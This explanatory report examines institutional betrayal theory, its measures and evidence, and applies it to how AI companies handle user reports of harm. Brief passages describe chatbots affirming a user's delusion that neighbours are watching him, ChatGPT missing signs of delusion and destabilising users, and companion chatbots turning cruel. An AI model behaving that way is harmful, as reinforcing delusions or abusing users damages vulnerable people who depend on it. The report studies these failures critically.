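# Institutional betrayal in how AI companies handle user reports of harm

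## What institutional betrayal is, and what counts as a report to an AI company

Institutional betrayal is harm that an institution does, by action or neglect, to people who trust or depend on it. Often the harm comes from how the institution responds to an earlier incident. Psychologists developed the idea by studying universities, churches and the armed forces, mostly in connection with sexual assault. The idea may also apply to companies that run chatbots and image generators, because people write to them to report that a product has hurt someone.

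In an invented example of the problem, Martin has talked to a chatbot most evenings for four months, and lately it has been agreeing with him that the neighbours are watching his house. His sister persuades him that they aren't. He copies out the worst exchanges, sends them to the company's support address and asks whether a person could look at them. Two days later the company emails him to thank him for his feedback, link to a help page about the limitations of AI, and tell him that his ticket is closed.

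What the chatbot did to Martin is the *first harm*. Any further distress or loss the email caused him is *added harm*. Whether the email counts as "betrayal" depends on a definition narrower than the everyday one.

### From betrayal trauma to institutions

The term grew out of betrayal trauma theory, which started with abused children. Jennifer Freyd, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, introduced the theory in a 1991 talk and stated it most fully in a 1996 book. Trauma researchers had traditionally treated fear as central to trauma's effects, but Freyd argued that betrayal is a separate dimension. An earthquake can be terrifying without involving any betrayal, while abuse by a parent may involve a great deal of betrayal and varying degrees of fear.

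Freyd argues in *What is a Betrayal Trauma?* that people are good at noticing when someone cheats them, and that the pain of noticing is useful because it drives them away from the cheat. But a small child can't leave a parent. A child who recognises the abuse may pull away, and the parent may then give less care or more violence, so the child may be safer not knowing. Freyd calls this not-knowing *betrayal blindness*. The theory predicts that betrayal by someone the victim trusts and needs will change how the victim processes and remembers it.

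The theory's claims about memory are its contentious part. A review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* of the 1996 book *Betrayal Trauma* began by observing that no other phenomenon of psychological trauma had stirred up as much controversy as recovered memory. The institutional version of the theory relies much less on these claims, since an institution can betray people without their forgetting anything. It keeps the emphasis on dependence and Freyd's point that a betrayal can happen without the victim recognising it as one.

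Freyd and her colleagues extended the theory from people to institutions in the late 2000s, and Smith and Freyd (2013) published the first empirical study of the idea, *Dangerous Safe Havens*. They argued that people trust and need a university or an army much as they do other people, and expect to be safe inside it. A soldier who is assaulted by a comrade has to go on serving. If the army also ignores the complaint, the theory predicts that the soldier will come out worse than the assault alone would explain. The field has since grown, and the *Tracking Research* database at Freyd's non-profit, the Center for Institutional Courage, lists more than 500 papers on settings such as schools, hospitals and the military.

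Most of this work uses the definition from Smith and Freyd's 2014 article, *Institutional Betrayal*, in which institutional betrayal occurs when an institution harms someone who trusts *or* depends on it. Dependence is enough without trust. Their example is someone from a marginalised group who has no faith in the legal system but needs it to get divorced. On her current website, Freyd adds in *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage* that a failure to prevent or respond counts where people had a "reasonable expectation of protection". She also separates practical harm from psychological harm. For Martin, the practical harm would be that the chatbot carries on as before, and the psychological harm would be whatever harm comes from sending those transcripts and getting a help page back.

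Before calling a company's response a betrayal, we need to establish a first harm and a relationship of trust or dependence. Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023), in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*, call the first harm the "index event", and they asked about betrayal only if an employee had reported one. Freyd generally uses the term more loosely. In *When Sexual Assault Victims Speak Out, Their Institutions Often Betray Them* (2018), she also counts discriminatory rules as betrayal, although the institution does that harm directly, with no earlier event. The stricter definition is the useful one for complaints about AI products, because a complaint is always about something that has already happened.

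Smith and Freyd also classify betrayals in two ways. An institution can betray by *commission* (doing something harmful) or by *omission* (failing to do what people could expect of it), and the betrayal can look *isolated* or *systemic*. They apply these distinctions to the case of Lizzy Seeberg, a nineteen-year-old student who reported that a University of Notre Dame football player had sexually assaulted her, and who died by suicide ten days later. The campus police took two weeks to interview the accused student, an omission, and the university refused to give her parents the records of her complaint, an act of commission. A disciplinary hearing later found the accused student not responsible. The betrayal may have looked isolated to Seeberg, who seems not to have considered whether other women had made similar complaints, but women who read about her afterwards had more reason to suspect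 a systemic problem.

For this reason Smith and Freyd speak of *apparently* isolated and *apparently* systemic betrayal. The same failure can look like either, depending on how much the person can see. They point out that people easily dismiss a one-off as a misunderstanding, and that omissions are hard to recognise when it isn't clear what the institution should have done. Martin has both problems. He can see only one ticket, so he can't tell whether many other people got the same email. There is also little settled custom about what a chatbot company owes someone who writes in as he did.

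Acts of commission are easier to spot. Freyd calls the most aggressive kind institutional DARVO, for "deny, attack, reverse victim and offender". For example, police might charge a woman with lying after she reports a rape.

### The questionnaire

Researchers mostly measure institutional betrayal with a checklist. The 2013 version, the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire, had seven items, and its successor, the IBQ-2, has twelve. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, print the full list in an interview study of people who had reported non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images made or shared without the depicted person's consent, AI-generated fakes included) to online platforms. The respondent thinks of an institution and says whether it played a part in the experience by:

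1. taking no steps beforehand to prevent this kind of thing
2. creating an environment where it seemed normal
3. creating an environment where it seemed more likely to happen
4. making it hard to report
5. responding inadequately to a report
6. mishandling the person's case
7. covering up what happened
8. denying what happened
9. punishing the person for reporting
10. suggesting that the matter might affect the institution's reputation
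11. leaving the person feeling that they were no longer a valued member
12. making it difficult for the person to remain a member

Items 6, 8, 10, 11 and 12 are the newer ones.

Smidt and colleagues offered "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and added up the yeses for a score from 0 to 12. Anyone with at least one yes counts as having experienced institutional betrayal. Qiwei and colleagues, however, describe the IBQ-2 as using graded ratings instead of yes or no. In *Isn't high school bad enough already?*, Lind, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2020) had students rate each of the twelve statements from 0 ("very false") to 3 ("very true"), for a maximum of 36. According to Dufour (2026), in *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire*, nearly every study that has used the questionnaire has changed it somehow. A score of 9 may therefore mean quite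 different things in different studies.

The checklist covers what the institution did rather than how betrayed the person felt. This follows from the theory, because if dependence makes people slow to see a betrayal, asking them whether they felt betrayed will miss some of the cases. Smith and Freyd compared the original version to a census, but the answers still reflect what respondents believe. People can't report a cover-up they don't know about, and some items, such as a place where the experience "seemed normal" or no longer feeling valued, are impressions as much as events.

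The one-item rule also sets a low bar. A company that did nothing in advance to prevent harm and a company that banned someone for complaining both count, though they are hardly equivalent. A total score helps only a little, because it counts kinds of conduct and ignores how bad each one was. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether the twelve items measure a single thing. Dufour describes one analysis of the IBQ-2 that separates the conditions leading up to the harm from the response to it, and another that finds a third component, the person's sense of belonging afterwards.

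Martin could fairly tick item 5, which would be enough under the one-item rule, provided he trusted or depended on the company. To assess this, the IBQ-2 has extra questions about whether the respondent identified with the institution or felt part of it, and whether they are still connected to it. Those questions fit a chatbot subscription much less obviously than they fit a university.

### Courage, fairness and some neighbouring ideas

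Although the bar is low, the two conditions keep most useless help-desk emails from counting as betrayals. If a company takes three weeks to refund a subscription, the customer has had poor service, but there was no earlier harm and probably not much dependence. The same delay is different for a person asking the company to take down a sexual deepfake of her. Qiwei and colleagues argue that reporting failures like this are more than usability flaws, because they add a new injury to the one she reported. Some cases will fall in between, and the questionnaire can't settle them.

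*Secondary victimisation* is a more closely related concept. It occurs when victims turn to the police, a hospital or a court and are disbelieved, blamed or refused help. Much of this is also institutional betrayal, but institutional betrayal also covers failures before the harm (the first three items on the list), and its definition includes the person's relationship with the institution.

*Moral injury* usually means the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral code. It is a condition of a person, whereas institutional betrayal is conduct by an institution. The two can occur together. A support worker who closes Martin's ticket because the rules require it, but thinks the rules are wrong, might suffer some moral injury while Martin suffers the betrayal. CIPSRT's *Institutional betrayal / Sanctuary trauma*, a glossary entry from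 a Canadian institute that studies the health of public safety workers, notes that people sometimes associate the two. It adds that institutional betrayal is not a diagnosis in either of the main psychiatric manuals.

*Institutional courage* is Freyd's name for the opposite conduct. Smidt and colleagues define it as "accountability, transparency, actively seeking justice, and making reparations where needed". The Center for Institutional Courage defines it as a commitment to truth and moral action despite risk and short-term cost, a loftier standard that would be harder to check. Freyd offers ten principles, among them responding sensitively to people who disclose harm, apologising, cherishing whistleblowers, publishing data and funding all of this work. Oregon State University is one of her examples. It publicly apologised to Brenda Tracy for how it had handled her report of rape more than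 a decade earlier, then hired her as a consultant on sexual assault.

Institutional courage is more than the absence of betrayal. Smidt and colleagues measure it with a separate eighteen-item questionnaire, so an institution can score on both in the same case, for instance by apologising warmly to someone whose complaint it had failed to act on for a year. Dufour (2024) notes in *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal* that studies of universities often use the plainer term "institutional support".

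*Procedural justice*, a concept from separate research on courts and policing, is how fair people judge the process behind a decision to be, apart from whether they like the result. Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide it into how fairly decisions are made and how fairly people are treated. The Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) at Yale Law School has turned the idea into advice for online platforms. SMGI's guide, *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, lists four ingredients: respect, a chance to give one's side, neutrality with transparency, and trustworthy motives. SMGI argues, for example, that a one-button appeal system gives people no voice and that a text box would give them some.

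Procedural justice requires neither a first harm nor any dependence, so it is useful for complaints that the word "betrayal" hardly fits. It is also easier to satisfy. A company could answer Martin courteously, explain who read his transcripts and how they reached their view, and still not change the chatbot. He might well consider that process fair, but item 1 on the checklist would still apply.

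### Four kinds of complaint

A *user report* is a message from a person telling a company that its AI system did harm. The sender need not be a user, and the message can arrive through any channel, such as a button in the app, a support email or a lawyer's letter. An *automated flag* is a mark that software puts on a conversation without anyone having complained.

Martin's report is of the most familiar kind, in which the product's output harmed the person using it. For example, a chatbot may encourage a delusion, or a companion chatbot (one that people use for an ongoing emotional relationship) may start producing cruel messages. In these cases the company built the product that did the harm, whereas in the campus cases another person typically did the first harm and the university was involved before or after it.

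Other complaints concern people who never used the product. For example, someone types a classmate's name into an image generator and gets a sexual fake of her. The classmate never agreed to any terms of service and may have no opinion of the company, so her tie to it can't be based on trust. If she has one, it is that she needs the company to act.

In a third group of complaints, users say the company was wrong to ban an account or remove something. The first harm is then the company's decision itself, with the loss of whatever the account held, and users usually complain through an *appeal*, a request that the company reconsider. SMGI gives the example of a parent whose photo of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler is removed from social media under a rule against child nudity. According to SMGI, most such parents accept the removal once somebody explains respectfully that the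 rule exists to keep predators away from such pictures.

The least familiar kind of complaint is about a *safety intervention*, a change the product makes when it flags a conversation as risky, such as switching to a different model, showing a warning or displaying a crisis-line message. The company intends this as protection, but a user who has just confided something painful may feel shut out and write in to say so. A company can easily read such a complaint as proof that the safeguard worked.

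The person who complains is often not the person who was harmed. Parents, partners and siblings write on behalf of someone who can't or won't, and they may never have had an account. Seeberg's parents were in roughly this position when the president of Notre Dame declined to speak with them. A depicted person, like the classmate above, may also act through someone else. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, as Qiwei and colleagues describe it, gives platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate imagery after a report from the victim or an authorised agent. It also lets a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, take a platform to court for failing to comply. For most other complaints, the company makes the first decision, and often the only one.

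## How much harm a bad institutional response adds

Martin was already doing badly when he wrote to the chatbot company. To know how much worse the help page made him, we would need to know how he would have fared if someone had read his transcripts and answered him, which nobody can observe.

Researchers study this added harm indirectly, by surveying people who have been through a similar initial harm. They ask how an institution behaved before and after it, and check whether the people who report more betrayal are also doing worse. In interviews, people who reported intimate imagery to online platforms also describe added harm, but the interviews don't measure it. The surveys that measure it were done in universities, workplaces, clinics and similar settings, not among users of AI products.

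### Students and sexual assault

Smith and Freyd gave an online survey to students at a large public university in the north-western United States, who took part for course credit and signed up without knowing the topic. Of the 345 women, 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience, which could range from giving in to a persistent partner to being physically forced. Of those 233, 46% said yes to at least one of the seven items on the original betrayal questionnaire.

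Most of the "yes" answers were about conditions before the assault. Fifty women said an institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal, and 39 said it had made them seem more likely. Twenty-one said it had made reporting difficult, and 20 said it had covered things up, but only nine reported an inadequate response and only five reported being punished. So the study is better evidence about institutions that fail to prevent harm than about those that respond badly to complaints.

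The women also completed a 40-item trauma symptom checklist with six scales. Smith and Freyd report that women who experienced betrayal had worse symptoms on four of them: anxiety, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), sexual problems, and a group of symptoms typical of sexual abuse survivors. They found no such difference for depression or sleep.

How much harm betrayal adds is harder to work out. Smith and Freyd's abstract gives figures of .10 to .17 for the four sets of symptoms. These are R² values, the share of the variation between people that a statistical model accounts for. The models include both betrayal and the number of unwanted experiences each woman had, and the number of experiences accounts for most of that share, so the figures can't be read as the effect of betrayal alone. Betrayal correlates with the four symptom scales at .12 to .16, compared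 with .28 to .38 for the number of experiences. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for betrayal is less than 3% on every scale.

Once the models included that number, betrayal by itself did not predict any of the six scales. Smith and Freyd's case depends on an interaction, in which betrayal seemed to matter more for women with more unwanted experiences. They write that this interaction was statistically significant for all four scales, but in their results table it is significant for only two, anxiety and the post-abuse symptoms. For the other two, the estimates are less than twice their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them. This is fairly weak support for the claim in the article's subtitle that institutional betrayal exacerbates sexual trauma.

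### Harassment at work

Smidt and colleagues ran a larger survey that measured institutional courage as well as betrayal. They recruited US adults who had worked full-time for at least six months through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After they removed bots and careless or impossible answers, 805 workers remained. The results cover only the 317 who reported any sexual harassment at work in the past year.

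About 55% of the 317 people reported at least one kind of betrayal, and 76% reported at least one kind of courage. The table shows how the two scores correlated with everything else Smidt and colleagues measured.

| Outcome | Correlation with betrayal | Correlation with courage |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −.36 | .36 |
| Commitment to the organisation | −.34 | .34 |
| Belief that the workplace treats men and women equally | −.35 | .25 |
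| Intention to leave within a year | .31 | −.24 |
| Avoiding work (e.g. wandering around looking busy) | .14 | −.14 |
| Trust in management | .00 | .14 |
| Depression symptoms | .30 | −.11 |
| Anxiety symptoms | .23 | −.03 |
| Physical symptoms | .24 | −.02 |

Betrayal was correlated with lower satisfaction and commitment and with more of all three sets of symptoms. Courage was correlated with higher satisfaction and commitment, but its correlations with the symptoms were too small to distinguish from zero. Smidt and colleagues' title claims that courage "protects employee health", which is more than these correlations support.

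The zero for trust in management is strange, because employees whose company covered up their harassment ought to trust its managers less. The trust scale may not have worked properly in this sample, since it also hardly correlated with job satisfaction (.12), while satisfaction and commitment correlated at .72.

The near-zero correlation between betrayal and courage (−.08) is also odd. Some courage items, such as "not covering up the experience", are betrayal items reversed, so one would expect a strong negative correlation. One possible reason is that respondents could answer "not applicable". An employee who never told anyone at work about the harassment might have chosen that for every item and scored zero on both questionnaires.

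Smidt and colleagues also tested whether the link between betrayal and its apparent consequences is weaker among more courageous employees. For job satisfaction, it was. Among employees with an average courage score, each further kind of betrayal went with a drop of 0.85 points in satisfaction, where the average satisfaction score was about 16. The published coefficients imply a drop of roughly 0.6 points for employees one standard deviation above average on courage, and 1.1 for those one standard deviation below.

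Allowing the slope to vary improved the model's predictions only slightly, even though that difference looks large. The share of variation in job satisfaction that the model explained rose from 23.7% to 25.4%. The gains for commitment and perceived equality were also small, at 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points.

Courage did not buffer against betrayal for the other six outcomes. Courage and betrayal did not interact for depression, anxiety, trust in management or the intention to leave. More courage went with less avoidance of work among employees who had experienced little or average betrayal, but made no visible difference for those who had experienced a lot, the opposite of what a buffer would do. More courage also went with fewer physical symptoms at very low levels of betrayal, but with more symptoms at very high levels.

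Smidt and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced a great deal of betrayal may see a supportive gesture as insincere, or that a few unusual respondents could account for the result. The low end of the pattern doesn't mean much, because they place it 1.5 standard deviations below the average betrayal score, or about minus 2.4 on a checklist that starts at zero. They also acknowledge that measuring so many outcomes made false positives more likely.

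### Later studies

Many other studies have also found the association with distress. *When Institutions Harm Those Who Depend on Them* (Christl, Pham and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review, which maps a body of research without pooling the results into a single estimate. It covers 37 empirical studies from 2011 to 2022, mostly about universities, the military and healthcare. The team's short summary, *When Institutions Betray* (2024), reports that 15 of the studies measured mental health, and that in all 15, people who had experienced both a trauma and institutional betrayal were more distressed than people who had experienced the trauma alone. Other studies in the review linked betrayal to burnout, absenteeism, lower self-esteem and worse academic performance.

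More recent work looks at harm that happens outside institutions. *A double betrayal* (2026) surveyed 117 Israeli women who had survived violence by a partner and had dealt with institutions because of it. Institutional betrayal helped to explain all four groups of trauma symptoms measured. The odds of symptoms serious enough to concern a clinician were 3% higher for each extra point of betrayal, which compounds to about 34% for a ten-point difference. These estimates account for how much violence the woman had experienced, her income, whether she had children with the abuser and whether she had had more than one abusive partner.

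*Broken trust* (Stricher-Stern, Shalev and Lahav, 2025) surveyed 178 Israeli mothers, 58 with an autistic child and 120 with a child who had a mental health disorder. Mothers who reported more institutional betrayal had more anxiety, more intrusive memories and more of the negative moods and beliefs associated with post-traumatic stress. This held after the researchers accounted for the mother's age and education, the child's condition and the number of traumatic events related to raising the child. These mothers were dealing with institutions on behalf of someone else, as Martin's sister would be if she wrote to the company herself.

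Betrayal may also make it harder to recover. Bruce, Little and colleagues (2025) used records from their specialist trauma clinic to compare 57 patients whose trauma involved institutional betrayal with 57 whose trauma did not. Many patients in both groups improved, but only 37% of the betrayed patients completed treatment, compared with 53% of the others. The betrayed patients were also more likely to leave by the third session. Bruce and colleagues point out that this is usually when patients start the difficult parts of therapy, such as facing reminders of the trauma, and that they need some trust in the therapist to try.

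If they are right, one institution's failure can keep people from getting help that another could have given them. But the groups are small, and by a rough calculation the true gap in completion could be anywhere from zero to about twice the observed 16 points. The study was also an audit of patients at one clinic, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Does the betrayal cause the distress?

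In most of the studies, people answered questions about the first harm, the institution's conduct and their symptoms in a single sitting. Of the 527 publications that the Center for Institutional Courage has sorted by method in its database, at least 155 include a one-time survey of this kind, fewer than twenty follow people over time, and fewer than twenty are experiments.

A one-time survey can't show whether the betrayal or the poor health came first. Betrayal may make people ill, but people who feel ill may also judge an institution more harshly, or remember its conduct as worse than it was. Someone who is depressed could mistake a slow reply for indifference. Broader research on trust has the same problem. *Trust and subjective well-being across the lifespan* (2025), a meta-analysis with about 2.5 million participants, was prompted partly by some longitudinal studies that had found that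 well-being predicts later trust and vice versa.

In *Taking Off the Rose-Colored Glasses*, Petruzzello, O'Sullivan and Belu (2025) asked 1,220 students at a Canadian university whether they had experienced sexual assault before university, during it, both or neither, and how far they trusted the university to look after students in a crisis. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.47 among students with no history of assault and 3.08 among students whose assault happened at university. Students assaulted before they enrolled also trusted the university less than those with no history of assault, averaging 3.30, even though the university had no part in what happened to them.

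So a bit under half of the gap in trust appeared among people the university had had no chance to protect from the assault. Some of them may have looked for help after they arrived and found it poor. It seems more likely that they became warier of institutions in general because of the assault itself or the depression and withdrawal that often follow it. Petruzzello and colleagues take both of these causes seriously. They also suggest that the gap might be larger among students with a recent assault simply because they had had less time to recover. Direct experience of the university's complaints process can't explain much of this larger gap, because only two of the 125 students whose assault happened at university had made a formal report to anyone (both found it entirely unhelpful).

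Defenders of the betrayal research can reply that the questionnaire covers conduct, and that low mood should affect memories of a punishment less than feelings of being let down. This is a good argument for the concrete items, but a weaker one for the items that Smith and Freyd's participants chose most often, about whether the assault *seemed* like no big deal or *seemed* more likely to happen.

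A second reply is that distress should affect people's answers across the board, but the results are more selective. In Smith and Freyd's study, betrayal had almost no correlation with depression (.03), where one would most expect low mood to distort memory. *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* found that, among US veterans who served after 9/11, feelings of betrayal helped explain the link between military sexual trauma and later PTSD and depression, but not the link between combat and those conditions. If distressed veterans simply saw betrayal everywhere, it should have helped explain both links. However, depression had the highest of the three symptom correlations in Smidt and colleagues' survey, so the pattern isn't consistent.

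The severity of the first harm could also explain part of the link between betrayal and symptoms. People who suffer a worse harm would have more symptoms however the institution responded. They may also get a worse response, or may just deal with the institution more, which gives it more chances to fail them. Smith and Freyd found that betrayal was about equally common whether the unwanted experience involved physical force, alcohol, verbal pressure or no coercion, and conclude that it is not merely a sign of how bad the assault was. This weakens the severity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because women who had had more unwanted experiences reported slightly more betrayal.

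This objection applies more strongly to Smidt and colleagues. They measured in detail how much harassment each person had experienced, but left this measure out of their models predicting satisfaction and symptoms. They did control for gender and, when predicting symptoms, for earlier trauma caused by someone close. With these controls, the standardised coefficients for betrayal (which can be read on roughly the same scale as correlations) fell to between .12 and .18. Earlier trauma was a much stronger predictor, at .35 to .39.

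The two Israeli surveys are better evidence against the severity objection, because betrayal still mattered after they controlled for the degree of partner violence and the number of traumatic events. But a count of traumatic events doesn't measure how bad each one was, so some of the apparent effect of betrayal could still be due to unmeasured severity.

All 15 studies found results in the same direction, which makes chance a poor explanation but does little to rule out the others. If the studies mostly share a design, a bias that affects one will tend to affect the rest of them in the same way.

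### How common is it?

The one-item rule is a separate problem with the prevalence figures. For *COVID-19-related institutional betrayal associated with trauma symptoms among undergraduate students*, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2021) adapted the twelve-item questionnaire to the pandemic and gave it to two samples of about 300 students each. In both, more than half reported at least one kind of betrayal by their university. The examples given with the items included emphasising how few students die of COVID-19, drawing attention to the university's finances and making it hard to ask questions. In the second sample, only 47 of the 283 students had tested positive. Many of the others may have had good reason to be angry with the university, but it is hard to say what their first harm was.

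Counting anyone who said yes to at least one item inflates some figures more than others. Smith and Freyd's 233 women averaged 0.72 items each, so the 46% who reported any betrayal must have averaged about one and a half. In Smidt and colleagues' study of employees, the women who reported any betrayal averaged nearly five kinds out of twelve, and the men nearly four. The 55% figure for workplaces therefore reflects more misconduct per person than the 46% figure for students. The 76% figure for courage has the same weakness, because one yes out of eighteen was enough and refraining from a cover-up counted.

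This doesn't weaken the correlations, because the researchers calculated them from total scores. In Adams-Clark and Freyd's second sample, students who reported more betrayal also had more trauma symptoms, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for gender, past trauma, and infection in the student or someone close to them.

### Longitudinal studies and an experiment

To tell whether institutional betrayal or poor health comes first, researchers need to measure people's health before the institution lets them down. *The lingering wounds of betrayal* (2025) uses a national sample of Israeli adults first surveyed in August 2023, two months before the October 7 attack. Researchers asked the same people in November 2023 about betrayal by trusted authorities or institutions, and measured their mental health again a year later. Six hundred people completed all three surveys.

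This design accounts for the possibility that the people who reported betrayal were already more anxious or depressed. But *The lingering wounds of betrayal* measured distress only before the attack and a year after it, not in the month when people reported betrayal. Someone badly shaken by the attack itself might have blamed the authorities more in November and still have been unwell a year later. The questions also came from research on moral injury and concerned a national catastrophe, which is very different from a complaint about a product.

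*Trust After Terror* followed survivors of the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya and their parents over two rounds. In both rounds, survivors' lower trust in institutions was moderately associated with more post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. Among parents, there was little association in the first round, except with trust in the legal system, but a pattern like the survivors' emerged in the second. The delay could mean that parents were reacting to how institutions treated them over the following months, or that their distress gradually reduced their trust.

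An experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers can't ethically assign real victims to a cover-up, but they can ask people to imagine one. In *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, Richie, Langhinrichsen-Rohling and colleagues (2026) asked 191 American students to imagine seeing a doctor about headaches or stomach pain. In the story, the clinic betrayed them in six ways, such as minimising their concerns and making it difficult to complain. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to read about an apology from the doctor, an apology from an administrator, a message that the clinic was changing its practices because of their experience, or no attempt at repair.

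The students rated how far the last interaction had repaired things, on a scale from 6 to 30. Those who read about no repair averaged 9.9. The administrator's apology averaged 16.3, the doctor's apology 19.0 and the promised change in practices 20.4, with no reliable difference between the last two. Measures of remaining betrayal and of trust showed a similar ranking. The doctor's apology accounted for about 35% of the variation in how students' betrayal scores changed, the promised change for 37% and the administrator's apology for 8.5%.

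The repair conditions together explained only 4% of the differences in how much the students expected to avoid healthcare, and only the doctor's apology reliably reduced expected avoidance compared with no repair. Richie and colleagues nevertheless describe organisational change in their highlights as particularly effective at reducing avoidance, which doesn't match their results.

The experiment is good evidence that a response can change how people feel about a betrayal, at least for healthy students a few minutes after reading about it. It doesn't show how much harm the betrayal did, because every student read about one. To measure that harm, the experiment needed a comparison group who read about a clinic that handled the same complaint well from the start. Hospitals have tried open disclosure and apology with real patients, which is a better test of repair.

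### What size of effect is plausible

The evidence supports a small association between institutional betrayal and psychological symptoms. The raw correlations in the two main surveys run from about zero to .30, and they fall to between .12 and .18 in the one that allowed for earlier trauma. An employee in Smidt and colleagues' survey who reported three more kinds of betrayal than a colleague would score about 0.8 points higher for depression, where the average was 5. Betrayal probably causes some of this association, since punishing people for reporting harassment very likely does them some harm. But no study has established how much it causes, and its effect could be well below the published figures.

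Betrayal is more strongly linked to what people think of the institution. It correlated at around −.35 with job satisfaction and commitment, sharing about 12% of its variation with each. These are also the outcomes that courage seemed to improve. The same doubts apply, because an employee who already dislikes her job may be more likely to call a response inadequate. If the pattern held for a chatbot company, a bad reply would be more likely to reduce Martin's goodwill toward it than to measurably affect his health.

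These averages may understate the harm in some cases, because the scores give every kind of misconduct equal weight and the worst kinds can be rare. Only five of the 233 women in Smith and Freyd's study said that an institution had punished them for reporting, far too few to estimate what it did to them. Proponents of the theory would add that betrayal blindness leads people to overlook betrayals and so hides part of the effect. This is possible, but they could give the same explanation if there were no effect.

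## Whether an AI company can betray its users in this sense

People join universities and armies, and can hardly avoid hospitals, but a chatbot user may have only given a company an email address and accepted its terms. Findings about students and soldiers may not apply to users unless they trust or depend on the company in a similar way to how students and soldiers trust or depend on their institutions.

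The original wording of Smith and Freyd's (2014) *Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* gives some grounds for doubting that an AI company can betray its users in this sense. Smith and Freyd ask respondents to think about "larger institutions to which you belong or have belonged", and give the military and organised religion as examples. Items 11 and 12 are about membership. Item 6, on mishandling a case, applies only "if disciplinary action was requested", which assumes there is someone to discipline.

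### Online platforms as institutions

Qiwei and colleagues present their study as the first to extend institutional betrayal theory to online platforms. Between April and August 2025 they interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had reported non-consensual intimate imagery of themselves. They recruited participants through Instagram adverts, university research pools, social media accounts popular with survivors, and an advocacy organisation. The incidents dated from 2011 to 2024, and five participants had been minors at the time. Interviews lasted 106 minutes on average, and a consultant with crisis-counselling training joined each one.

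Two researchers independently coded three transcripts, using the IBQ-2 items as labels for matching passages, and then resolved differences in their coding. The team then coded all 13 transcripts and looked for platform-specific patterns under each item. They also marked passages in which people described trusting or depending on a platform. The table paraphrases their examples.

| IBQ-2 item | Example on an online platform |
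|---|---|
| 1. No steps to prevent it | Not using digital fingerprints to catch known images; not training moderators |
| 2. Made it seem normal | Little visible enforcement; rules that are hard to find; jokes about the abuse |
| 3. Made it more likely | Algorithms that recommend the images; no verification of accounts |
| 4. Made it hard to report | Confusing forms with many steps and no clear contact |
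| 5. Responded inadequately | Late or generic replies that don't give the outcome |
| 6. Mishandled the case | Letting the abuser back, or revealing who made the report |
| 7. Covered it up | Ignoring the wider problem; leaving incidents out of transparency reports |
| 8. Denied it | Finding no harm despite the evidence |
| 9. Punished the person | Banning the account that made the report |
| 10. Raised its own reputation | No example |
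| 11. Left the person feeling less valued | No example |
| 12. Made it hard to stay | People leave the platform or avoid parts of it |

Items 4 and 5 came up most. An impersonator had stolen one participant's erotic photos and was using a fake Instagram account to solicit the participant's followers for sex. The reporting form made the participant choose between impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content, so they searched online for the category most likely to get a response. Another participant found that she couldn't report a man who was threatening her on Reddit because she had repeatedly blocked and unblocked him. A third said that a photo of her stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then people had copied it to other sites.

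Punishment was less common but had lasting effects. Moderators on Discord banned a participant for "teen self-endangerment" after she reported a man who had offered her money for sexual images while she was a minor. When she later reported him to Reddit, she left out details because she feared a second ban.

The blank for item 11 is odd, because several people described losing their sense of belonging. One used to post their "every thought" and now hardly posts.

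With 13 interviews, the study can show that these things happen but not how often. No participants filled in the questionnaire, so there are no scores to compare with those of students or employees. Coding the interviews against a list of betrayals is also likely to turn up more bad conduct than good. Three participants finished reporting within about twelve hours, and one was glad of the emails telling them which links had been taken down. On the other hand, Qiwei and colleagues recruited only people who had at least started to report, so they missed anyone who gave up before that. None of the platforms was a chatbot, and in every case another person caused the initial harm.

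Participants had already relied on platforms for friendship, work and, during the pandemic, much of their social life. The study's most useful finding for AI products is that they depended on platforms in a new way after the abuse, because they thought nobody else could get the images removed. One participant had tried the police, and an officer pointed out that the participant had taken the photos and put them on Snapchat. Some participants expected platforms to treat them well and others expected to be ignored, but Qiwei and colleagues found that all of them reported because they saw few other options. This kind of dependence starts with the harm, and a person can have it without liking the company or belonging to anything.

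### The same items applied to AI products

The next table is this report's own attempt to do the same for AI products, and none of the researchers cited for its examples proposed it. The example for item 1 comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. The example for item 3 comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a newspaper investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Every example from item 4 onwards comes from users' accounts in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), for which Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. A dash means no documented example.

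| IBQ-2 item | Example from an AI product |
|---|---|
| 1. No steps to prevent it | OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes missed signs that users were delusional or had grown emotionally dependent on it |
| 2. Made it seem normal | – |
| 3. Made it more likely | OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT in a way that unintentionally destabilised some users |
| 4. Made it hard to report | Technical faults kept a user from posting in a company's reporting channel |
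| 5. Responded inadequately | OpenAI left a formal disability complaint unanswered for over a month |
| 6. Mishandled the case | – |
| 7. Covered it up | Developers deleted negative posts from a forum |
| 8. Denied it | A developer told users that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves |
| 9. Punished the person | Developers blocked people who asked questions in good faith |
| 10. Raised its own reputation | – |
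| 11. Left the person feeling less valued | A user felt that company leaders were portraying people with AI companions as weird |
| 12. Made it hard to stay | A user left the companion app Nomi.AI because its developers were confrontational with people who raised problems |

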